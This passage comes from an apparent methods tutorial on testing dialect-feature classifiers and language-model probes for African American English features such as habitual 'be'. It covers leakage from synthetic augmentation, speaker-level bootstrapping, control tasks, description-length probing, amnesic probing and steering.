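This is an illustration, and the real Transformer may have learned a lot of grammar. Porwal and colleagues report a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.92, which imply a precision of about 0.96. Their model therefore raised some false alarms that the imaginary detector would not, and it must have found at least a few natural examples. But a detector could score at least as high without having learned the feature.

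Near-copies are a further problem. With 517 originals and about 3,200 synthetic sentences, each original has about six variants. If the researchers assigned sentences to folds at random after augmentation, practically every synthetic test sentence had its original or another variant of that original in the training data. The chance that all six of these related sentences land in the same fold as the test sentence is one in a million.

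Previlon and colleagues warn that filtering only the augmented data introduces another bias. The filter rejected synthetic sentences that matched patterns of non-habitual "be", such as a modal directly before the verb. Some natural habitual sentences also match these patterns, and in the data of Santiago et al. the filter wrongly removed 61 of 477. No such exceptions remained among the synthetic habitual sentences, so models that received the patterns as input had an unusually easy task.

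This weakens the comparison with prompted models. Porwal and colleagues conclude that the Transformer outperforms GPT-4o mini on habitual be, with an F1 of 0.92 against a weighted F1 of 0.74. Unlike GPT-4o mini, the Transformer had trained on thousands of sentences from the program that produced most of the positive test examples. Comparing the models on the 52 natural positives would be much more informative.

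A sound version would split the natural data first, alter both positive and negative training sentences, and leave the test set unchanged. Researchers can then look for remaining near-copies by measuring distances between sentence vectors. *The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification* (2026) has two reviewers check each synthetic example, then measures the average cosine distance from each approved example to all real training examples of its class. The distance to the nearest training sentence is better for finding copies, because a sentence can have a high average distance and still duplicate one example.

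### Natural and artificial test sentences

Synthetic text can be useful for training, but a score on it is little evidence of how a classifier handles real speech, even when the sentences are grammatical. Researchers often produce AAE test material by applying rules to standard English or by asking a language model to rewrite it. De Timmerman and colleagues warn that such text may reproduce stereotyped or inauthentic patterns. They cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which human rewrites hurt models' reasoning more than rule-made ones did, which suggests that rule-made text is also easier to process. The more direct objection for a feature detector is that if a program inserts habitual *be* by rule, a classifier that learns the rule gets a perfect score, regardless of how speakers use the form.

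Human-written sentences can be unsuitable too. *Finding A Voice* (2025) tests a prompted feature tagger on sentences from published descriptions of AAE. Linguists choose such examples because they are clear, and a language model's training data may have included them next to the name of the feature they illustrate. Lyrics and social media posts are authentic but often stylised.

Interviews are closer to ordinary speech, though speakers may shift towards standard English with an unfamiliar interviewer. De Timmerman and colleagues therefore used only the 48 CORAAL interviews in which the interviewer was African American and had a close relationship with the speaker. This makes the test more natural but narrows the range of speech the score applies to. CORAAL is also public, so its transcripts may be in a prompted model's training data.

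### Sentences from one speaker are not independent

A test set can contain many examples of a dialect feature but draw most of them from a few interviews. Moeller, Davis and colleagues (2024) found 87 dropped copulas in 16 oral history interviews, but 50 came from three interviews, and three others had none. Habitual be occurred only three times. If a detector handles one talkative person's speech badly, it will make many related errors, and a confidence interval that treats those errors as independent will be too narrow.

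A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of examples:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of examples and *ρ* is the correlation between the detector's results on two examples from the same interview. The cluster size *m* is the sum of the squares of the number of examples in each interview, divided by *n*, which gives the largest interviews the most weight. For the 87 dropped copulas, *m* is 12.9. They would carry as much information as about 26 independent examples if *ρ* were 0.2, and about seven if *ρ* were 1, meaning that the detector got either every example in an interview right or every one wrong.

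Resampling sentences doesn't reveal this problem. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 2,000 random sentences from CORAAL ten times, found similar feature frequencies each time, and took this as evidence of stability despite differences in time and place. But each draw mixes the same speakers in roughly the same proportions, so the result shows that 2,000 sentences are enough to estimate the corpus average, not how much speakers or regions differ.

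To get an interval that reflects differences between speakers, a researcher can run the bootstrap on speakers instead of sentences or segments:

1. List the *k* speakers in the test set.
2. Draw *k* of them at random, allowing repeats.
3. Collect all the test sentences of each speaker drawn, including them twice if the speaker was drawn twice.
4. Compute the score on this collection, then repeat and read off the interval as in the ordinary bootstrap.

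Suppose a detector finds all ten dropped copulas from one speaker, all five from a second and none of five from a third. Its recall is 0.75. Resampling the 20 examples gives an interval of about 0.55 to 0.90, while resampling the three speakers gives 0 to 1. The wider interval is the appropriate one for a claim about new speakers, since the detector missed every example from one of the three. With so few speakers, even resampling by speaker is unreliable, and listing each speaker's score is more useful.

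To compare two detectors, the researcher scores both on each draw and records the difference. De Timmerman and colleagues did this with interview segments, and acknowledge that segments from the same interview are not fully independent. Their 100 segments came from at most 48 interviews, so they could repeat the analysis by speaker with little extra work.

When a feature is rare, some draws may not contain it, and recall for those draws is undefined. If three of 16 interviews contain habitual be, this will happen in about 4% of the draws. The researcher should report how often it happens instead of silently dropping those draws.

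### Which split to choose for a small corpus

For a corpus with a few dozen speakers and perhaps a hundred positives, a reasonable order of preference is:

1. **A second natural corpus.** The test takes no sentences away from training and changes speakers, topics and transcribers together. The labels must follow the same definition in both corpora.
2. **Cross-validation by speaker, with shared interviews kept together.** Every positive serves once as a test example, so little is wasted. This should be the main score when there is no second corpus.
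3. **One region held out at a time.** This is a stricter test, but only regions with enough speakers and positives give a usable score.
4. **Words or sentence frames held out, within the split by speaker.** On their own, these splits leave the same speakers and topics on both sides. Added to a split by speaker, they test whether the classifier has learned more than particular phrases.
5. **A random split by sentence.** It is worth running for comparison, because a large gap between it and the split by speaker suggests that the classifier relies on the speaker or topic.

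Whichever split researchers use, they should make it before they augment the data, choose a layer or set a threshold. If they tune any of these on the test speakers, those speakers are no longer new.

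## Designing control tasks and baselines for a probe

Holding out speakers and words limits how much a probe can gain by memorising, but a small corpus doesn't always have enough data for this. Even a good split doesn't show how much of a high score comes from the language model's activations and how much from the probe's own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave the same probe a second task that it could solve only by memorising.

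### Building the control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They built the control task as follows.

1. List every word type in the corpus. "Dog" is one type, however often it occurs.
2. Draw a tag at random for each type, using the real frequencies of the tags.
3. Give every occurrence of a type the tag drawn for it, regardless of context.
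4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, with these tags as labels.
5. Test it on the usual test sentences, with tags from the same list.

If "dog" is randomly assigned the preposition tag, it keeps that tag in both training and testing. Neither the word's meaning nor its grammar predicts the tag, so the probe has to recognise the word from the activation vector and remember its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

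Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word from its context.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
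| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets the probe combine the numbers in the vector in more complicated ways. Adding one with 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. The probe could have reached most of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags by memorising words, so that result is poor evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not help here. Fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all helped, though only at some settings.

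A flexible probe can combine features by itself, as well as memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that the larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular. They suspected that it had found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them. A flexible probe could similarly combine "contains *be*" with "no auxiliary before it" to identify habitual *be*, even if the model never combines them. The control task doesn't measure this ability, since arbitrary tags give the probe nothing to combine.

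### The dispute over complex probes

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag. A lookup table with no learned weights can solve such a task by returning the tag each word had in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. Pimentel and colleagues also asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when memorising words is part of knowing a language.

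Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that only memorising could solve, so the lookup table is less of a problem than it sounds. But the missing ambiguity means that the real and control tasks differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the probe. Subtracting one accuracy from the other to get a selectivity of 4.5 therefore doesn't show that 4.5 points of the score came from the activations and the other 92.8 from memory.

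The larger objection from Pimentel and colleagues is that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, because it gives the tightest estimate of how much information the activations carry about the label. In the earlier example, where half the sentences contain habitual *be*, a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits showed that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. If a deeper probe reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, they carry at least 0.9. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter. Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that learning the task and finding the structure are the same thing.

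Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that, under this definition, probing BERT reveals nothing about BERT. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. The raw text of "Sue be singing" already contains all the information a probe could find in BERT's vectors. They suggested that the field should work out how to define ease of extraction instead.

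In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Liang and two colleagues replied that mutual information was the wrong goal. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, but only the readable version is useful to someone without the key. They instead measured usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest average loss any probe in the family can achieve. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. The choice of family is therefore a hypothesis about how the model arranges the information.

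Whether a deep probe is suitable depends on the claim. A deep probe that succeeds on new sentences is good evidence that habitual *be* is decodable, even if its selectivity is low. But people can usually recognise habitual *be* from the words alone, so a sufficiently powerful probe should succeed on any activations that preserve the words. Showing that the language model has made the feature easy to read therefore requires a restricted probe, or a comparison with how well the probe does without the model.

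Even a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels perfectly when it has more weights than training examples, as it does with 4,096 numbers in each vector and 1,000 training sentences. Hewitt and Liang had far more data, about 40,000 training sentences with a label for every word. Dialect researchers often have only a few hundred positive examples, so they need to check their linear probes too.

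### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions require few bits.

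Bob also needs the probe. In the variational code, Alice sends him its weights, which adds to the length of her message, but weights that needn't be precise take fewer bits. In the online code, she never sends the weights. She sends a small block of labels without a probe, and then both train the same probe on that block. She uses it to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. If the probe can learn a pattern from few examples, Alice needs fewer bits from early on.

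In an invented example, Alice sends a set of 1,000 sentences, half with habitual be, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes one bit per label.

| Labels | Average bits per label in each block | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 100 + 50 + 60 + 120 = 330 |
| Control | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 100 + 100 + 180 + 300 = 680 |

Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's first contextual layer. It was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on control tags, but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control tags, so reaching a similar accuracy on the control tags took much more effort. On the word vectors below that layer, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter code, 163 kilobits against 267. Code lengths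 also changed less than accuracies when Voita and Titov varied the size of the probe.

The online code is the easier one to apply to dialect data because it needs only an ordinary probe trained repeatedly. All of a speaker's examples should go in the same block, or the probe will shorten the code by recognising speakers it has already seen. The code will also be very short if formality predicts the label and is easy to read from the activations, so a short code isn't evidence against a shortcut.

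### Controls that measure different things

Researchers use "control" and "baseline" for several comparisons that rule out different explanations.

| Comparison | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Real labels shuffled across all examples | The classes are unequal, or the procedure leaks labels |
| One arbitrary label for each word type | The probe can memorise words |
| Real labels, untrained model | The input and the architecture supply enough to predict the label |
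| Real labels, word embeddings or n-grams | The surface words supply enough |

When a researcher shuffles labels across individual sentences, memorising the training labels doesn't help on the test set, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal should score at chance. Hewitt and Liang distinguished their control task from this kind of randomness, but the two are easy to confuse. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning that the label stays fixed for each word type.

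In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) studied two centuries of parliamentary speech in five languages and trained linear probes to check what linguistic information sentence vectors contained. They computed selectivity from permuted labels, citing Hewitt and Liang. One task was to classify speech acts into three classes. The first three columns of figures below come from their results, and the last two are calculated from those by subtraction.

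| Language | Largest class | Probe accuracy | Selectivity | Control accuracy | Lead over largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| German | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Polish | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Turkish | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The Italian probe beats the majority baseline by one point but has a selectivity of 0.55. Its control probe scored far below that baseline, and subtracting such a low score makes the real probe look good. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes would have scored about 0.92, so the control probe must have chosen the rare classes much more often than they occur, perhaps because the training gave all classes equal weight.

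Bhatia and colleagues warned that accuracy is misleading when one class dominates, and published the majority-class shares so readers could check. They also advised caution about tasks with low selectivity. But they give speech-act selectivity as 0.05 to 0.21 in the text, which doesn't match the Italian and Turkish figures in their own table. Under their rule, the Italian and Turkish probes would need the least caution, even though they beat the baseline by only one and three points.

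**Untrained models.** Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in its context layers. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% on the second layer of the trained model. Random layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, which the probe can learn from.

The control task separated the two models better, with accuracy of 75.7% on the untrained model and 65.2% on the second layer of the trained model. Hewitt and Liang argued that word identities are harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must rely on something the model learned. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the same results called for a stronger probe, since the trained layer may hold its information in a less accessible form.

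An untrained model is a useful baseline for habitual "be" because it passes cues such as a following "-ing" verb to the probe without having learned any grammar. The researcher should say which parts of the model are untrained and repeat the test with several sets of random weights.

Shuffled labels can't replace a word-based baseline, because a probe that relied entirely on vocabulary would also fall to chance when the labels were shuffled. In a small experiment in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained a probe to tell reasoning problems from factual questions, using a small language model's activations on 400 examples. The probe's accuracy was 99.75%, and it fell to 48.75% with shuffled labels, about chance for two equal classes. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 96%, and one that used only prompt length reached 64.75%.

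Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a fastText baseline, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT gave more information than fastText about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It gave more information about the grammatical relation between two words in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the initial uncertainty. Some of the estimated gains for part of speech were negative because the probes were imperfect; the true gain cannot be negative.

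For habitual "be", a baseline that uses context-free vectors should also receive the words around "be", for example four on each side. The vector for "be" is the same in every sentence, so a probe that reads only that vector performs at chance, and any contextual model will seem to add a great deal.

Subtracting the baseline's score can still give the wrong answer if the activations and the words help with different sentences. *Conditional probing* trains one probe on the baseline and the activations together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their scores is what the activations add. Suppose the nearby words give 85% accuracy, the activations alone also give 85%, and the two together give 95%. The activations then contribute nothing according to subtraction, but ten points according to conditional probing. In ELMo, subtraction suggested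 that part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two context layers. With conditional probing it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so much of the apparent loss was of information already available from the word itself.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, added an upper limit to the comparison. The floor is the score that simple inputs allow, the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the share of the gap that the probe covers is

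(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg compared published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with a classifier that used only n-grams from the conversations. The probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and the n-gram classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98. The users were role-played and the conversations were written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores couldn't show whether the model represented the attributes.

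Other published probes held up better. One set, trained to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations. The n-gram classifier fell to 0.49 because the wording it had learned from the number statements didn't help with translations.

### A control task for habitual be

The original control task doesn't work on data like the CORAAL sentences that Previlon and colleagues used, where every sentence has exactly one "be". The task assigns an arbitrary label to each word type, so a probe trained on the vector at "be" has only one label to predict. Any probe gets 100% on it, and selectivity can't be positive. The researcher has to assign the arbitrary labels by something that varies between sentences and that the probe might memorise.

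Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, solved a similar problem. They took activation vectors from a model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict whether copying a vector into another run would produce the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting their position alone. They used two controls. One gave all vectors at the same position a single random label. The other shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which vectors were labeled successful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average ROC-AUC was 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 with one random label per position and 0.552 with labels shuffled within positions.

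For habitual be, the word after "be" can take the place of the position:

1. Record the next word in every sentence, such as "working" or "in".
2. Draw "present" or "absent" at random for each next word, and give that label to all its sentences in both training and test data.
3. Train the probe with the settings chosen for the real task, and test it on the same test sentences.
4. Repeat with about twenty different draws, because a few common words can dominate any one of them.
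5. Separately, shuffle the real labels among sentences with the same next word, within the training set and within the test set, and train and test again.

In this invented example, there are 1,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences. Half of each set has habitual be, and every next word in the test set also occurs in training. In 80 test sentences, the next word is one that follows habitual be 90% of the time. In the other 120, it is one that does so 23% of the time. Someone who knew only these rates would answer "present" for the 80 and "absent" for the 120, and get 72 + 92 = 164 right, or 82%.

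| Labels and input | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels, activations | 92% | 94% |
| One arbitrary label per next word | 62% | 91% |
| Real labels shuffled within each next word | 80% | 81% |
| Real labels shuffled across all sentences | 50% | 50% |
| Real labels, untrained model | 79% | 85% |
| Real labels, four words on each side of "be" | 83% | 86% |

Selectivity is 30 points for the linear probe and 3 for the probe with a hidden layer, so a researcher who looked only at selectivity would have dismissed the second probe's result. That probe can clearly memorise next words, but this can't explain its 94% accuracy, because knowing the next word gets only 82%. It must distinguish some sentences that have the same next word. Its 13-point lead over the control with labels shuffled within each next word shows this directly.

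The bottom row limits what we can claim for either probe. The linear probe reaches 83% accuracy with nearby words alone and nine points more with the activations. If the ceiling is 100%, those nine points cover 53% of the gap between the 83% baseline and the ceiling. If 3% of the sentences are impossible to label from text, the ceiling is about 97% and the share rises to 64%. The two-point difference between the probes is too small to interpret with 200 test sentences.

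These figures apply only when the classes are the same size. In the natural test set of 52 habitual and 402 other sentences, a probe that always answers "absent" would be about 89% accurate on a typical control task, so even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of only about 11 points. With unequal classes, the researcher should calculate selectivity from ROC-AUC scores instead of accuracy, or balance the data for this comparison.

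Assigning control labels by sentence frame suits constructed data, in which many sentences share a template. But with only eight frames, a single random draw of labels is not enough. If each frame has one real label, about one draw in fourteen will match the real labels, or reverse them, on at least seven of the eight frames, making the control task almost the same as the real one. Frames also differ in grammar, so a probe may succeed on arbitrary frame labels because the activations encode the grammar well, rather than because the probe can memorize labels.

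For interviews, the natural control task gives each speaker an arbitrary label. A high score on this task means that the probe can recognise people from their vocabulary, topics or transcription. A dropped copula leaves no word to base a label on, so the researcher can assign labels by the subject or by the word after the gap.

All these controls need units from the training data to recur in the test data. If the test contains only new words, memorising the training words doesn't help, and the control score falls to chance or below. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the training and test data shared no n-gram types, and the control probes had negative *R*² scores (*R*² is 0 for always predicting the average). Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*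 (2026) gives the same kind of split as a reason to leave out control tasks. That is sensible, but the split doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Researchers can compute selectivity on a split where words recur and report accuracy on held-out words separately.

Ordinary test data expose some memorisation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 591 probes that fitted their training data well, of which 165 generalised to test data and 426 collapsed. The test scores were enough to detect this failure, though the paper presents it as the one control tasks were designed to detect. Control tasks are for memorisation that test scores miss because the same words, frames or speakers appear in both the training and test data.

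### Reading low and high selectivity

Low selectivity means that the probe could have reached a similar score by memorising, but it doesn't show that the probe did so on the real task or that the activations lack the feature. The usual next step is to shrink the probe or increase its weight penalty, using development data to choose the setting. If accuracy on the real labels stays high while control accuracy falls, as it did for a probe with ten hidden units on ELMo, memorisation becomes a much less likely explanation.

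High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe memorised the chosen unit, but a probe that relies on a shortcut can also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. In the earlier case, the positive examples came from interviews and the negatives from newspapers. With invented numbers, a linear probe that detects only that difference might score 99% on the real labels and 60% on arbitrary labels assigned by next word. Its selectivity would be 39 points, higher than that of the linear probe in the worked case, even though it had learned nothing about "be".

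Assigning the arbitrary labels by source would reveal this problem. With only two sources, each random assignment either gives both the same label or reproduces the real labels, sometimes swapped. The probe would do as well on the control task as on the real one, so selectivity would be about zero. But a researcher who thought the source might be a cue could find the problem faster by counting the labels in each source.

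## Testing whether the model uses the feature

Testing a probe on new speakers and comparing it with control tasks and word-based baselines help to establish that the model's activations carry information about habitual be, but the model may make its predictions without using that information. To find out whether it does use it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes, or study behaviour that depends on the feature.

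### Networks encode things they don't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built tasks in which they controlled whether a property was useful. In the simplest, a network received two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter, following a different rule in each version of the task, then trained a probe to detect the "c" from the network's vector for a string. The majority baseline, the accuracy a probe would get by always guessing the more common answer, was 50.2%.

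| Strings that contained "c" | Accuracy on the task | Probe's accuracy for "c" |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 100% | 90.3% |
| First strings beginning with "a" | 100% | 93.6% |
| All strings beginning with "a" | 100% | 91.1% |
| Both strings, whenever the first letters matched | 100% | 100% |

In the first version, "c" was unrelated to the answer, yet the probe detected it 90.3% of the time. In the third, the network could have solved the task by checking whether both strings or neither contained "c", and the probe scored 91.1%. A probe can therefore score about 90% whether the cue is useless or sufficient for the task. Smaller networks retained less information about "c", so some of the encoding seems to come from spare capacity.

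The same thing happened with real sentences. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task, but a probe recovered it from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The probe's test sentences had different verbs from its training sentences, so it had not simply memorised the verbs. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random ones, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% baseline.

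Language models differ from these networks in that almost any regularity in text can help them predict the next word. The experiments show that a probe's accuracy would not reveal whether a language model ignored dialect features, but they don't show that language models do ignore them.

### Removing the feature

In amnesic probing, researchers remove a property from the activations and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

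1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation vectors.
2. Remove from each vector *h* the part that lies along the probe's weights *w*, using the formula with which Li and Kim removed plausibility from a probe's weights. The probe's weighted sum *w*·*h* is then zero for every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does at most one point better than the majority baseline.
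4. Feed the changed vectors to the rest of the model and measure its predictions.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

The table gives results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
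|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about four, so BERT's final step depends on something the procedure removed. Removing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, although a probe could decode that information well.

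A null result like this one applies only to the layer, task and removal method tested. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the feature from what remains. After the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points.

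Average accuracy can also hide a large effect on one type of word. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Habitual be is so rare that a model could lose it completely with almost no change in average accuracy, so researchers should measure predictions in sentences that contain it.

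A positive result can come from damage to correlated information. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and even removing that many at random destroyed most of the model's ability to predict words. Elazar and colleagues tested for such damage by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing those had destroyed other information too.

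If a probe for habitual be relies partly on informality, removing its directions would make the model worse at predicting casual words, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the model uses habitual be. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring behaviour that only the feature should affect. After "Sue be at the grocery store", for example, a model that has learned the form's meaning should assign a higher probability to "every Saturday" than to "right now". If removing the probe's directions shrinks that difference but leaves it intact after "Sue is usually at the grocery store", general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Removing a direction for informality should then have little effect on the difference after either sentence.

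### Adding a direction

Steering is the opposite intervention. The researcher takes the average activation on text with a property, subtracts the average on text without it, and adds the resulting vector *v* to the activations while the model runs: *h*′ = *h* + *λv*, where *λ* sets the strength. If the output changes as expected, later layers respond to that direction, but the result is informative only if random vectors of the same length don't have the same effect. Even then, it doesn't prove that those layers rely on the direction in ordinary text, because a large *λ* can produce activations that no real sentence would. If nothing changes, *λ* may have been too small or the layer wrong, so a null result is informative only if the researcher has tried several layers and strengths.

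Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared steering with probing in 25 models and six languages. Their linear probes identified English inflections, such as past tense or plural, with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer and selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. For steering, they took the vector for a word such as "jumped", added the average difference between "-ing" and past-tense forms, and checked whether the word now counted as an "-ing" form. Moderate steering strengths changed the category in most models.

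However, the trained probe decided what counted as a change, not the model's output. Adding *λv* to the activations changes a linear probe's score from *s* to

*s*′ = *s* + *λ*(*w*·*v*).

If the score *s* is −2 and *w*·*v* is 0.6, a strength *λ* of 5 raises the score to 1 and changes the classifier's answer. Any linear probe whose average score is higher for one category than for the other has a positive *w*·*v*, so a large enough *λ* will always change the answer, even if the rest of the model doesn't use the direction. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured the classifier and not what the model generates.

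Their more useful result is that steering weakened in some layers while the probe's accuracy stayed high. They attribute this to compression, in which a few directions account for nearly all the variation among a layer's activations. The evidence is mixed. Steering weakened most clearly in DeBERTa-v3-Large, about three quarters of the way through the network and at every steering strength. Yet the paper groups DeBERTa with the models that compress gradually, and finds sharp compression in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Whatever the cause, steering won't necessarily work well in a layer where a probe does.

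Compression also weakens the random-direction control in amnesic probing. If a few directions carry most of the variation, removing random ones will leave most of that variation intact and do little harm to the model's performance. A fairer control removes directions for some other property that a probe can decode equally well.

### Restoring corrupted activations

A third method corrupts the input, then restores one activation at a time. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) used it in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* to find the layers that affect whether a model continues a text in AAE or mainstream English. The example below uses invented numbers, and a positive preference means the model favours AAE.

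1. Run an AAE sentence normally, save the activations, and compare the log-probabilities of an AAE continuation and a mainstream one. The preference for AAE is 1.2.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors of the words that carry AAE features, and run the sentence again. The preference falls to −0.8.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at one layer and one word. The preference rises to 0.7.
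4. Do this for each layer and each relevant word, and average over many sentences.

In this example, restoring one activation recovers 1.5 of the 2 points lost, so that activation must carry information that the noise destroyed, and the later layers must use it to choose a continuation. If restoring an activation recovers nothing, the information may still matter but be stored in several places, so that restoring one isn't enough. If the noise hardly changed the preference, there is little to recover.

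A positive result shows that the model uses something about the damaged words, but not necessarily their grammar. Noise on "ain't nobody" hides the words themselves along with the negation. A more specific test would use a minimal pair, such as "They be working late" and "They are working late". A researcher could copy the activation at "late" from the first sentence into the second and check whether "every night" becomes a more likely continuation. Copying at "late" instead of "be" avoids directly inserting the word "be", though the activation at "late" may still record that "be" occurred.

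### Steering with a direction for a whole dialect

Wu and colleagues used restoration to choose four layers in each of six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and steered in those layers. They had Gemini 3 Flash translate tweets in AAE into mainstream English, which gave 17,479 usable pairs. From 7,000 of these pairs, they computed the average difference in activations between the AAE and mainstream versions, and added that difference at every word.

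The experiment measured how steering affected the models' choices, which makes it a better test than using a probe. Each model received the beginning of a text in AAE or mainstream English and chose between a continuation in AAE and one in mainstream English. After an AAE beginning, steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 points, to between 50% and 66%. After a mainstream beginning, the share changed by at most three points, so steering didn't make AAE more likely everywhere. Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which were which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%.

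The models' choices before steering also show that they were using the dialect of the context. All six chose AAE more often after an AAE beginning than after a mainstream one, by 12 to 30 points, even though they usually chose mainstream English. Phi-4, for example, chose AAE 39% of the time after an AAE beginning and about 11% after a mainstream one. The exact figures are less reliable. In the larger audit that preceded the steering experiment, Gemma-3 chose AAE after AAE 63% of the time, compared with 43% in the steering test, and DeepSeek-R1 chose about evenly after either variety.

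None of this is evidence about habitual be. In one of the paper's examples, the AAE continuation has "Imma" where the mainstream one has "I'm going to", and a vector computed from such pairs captures spelling and vocabulary along with grammar. If the effects of different features simply add up, the average difference is

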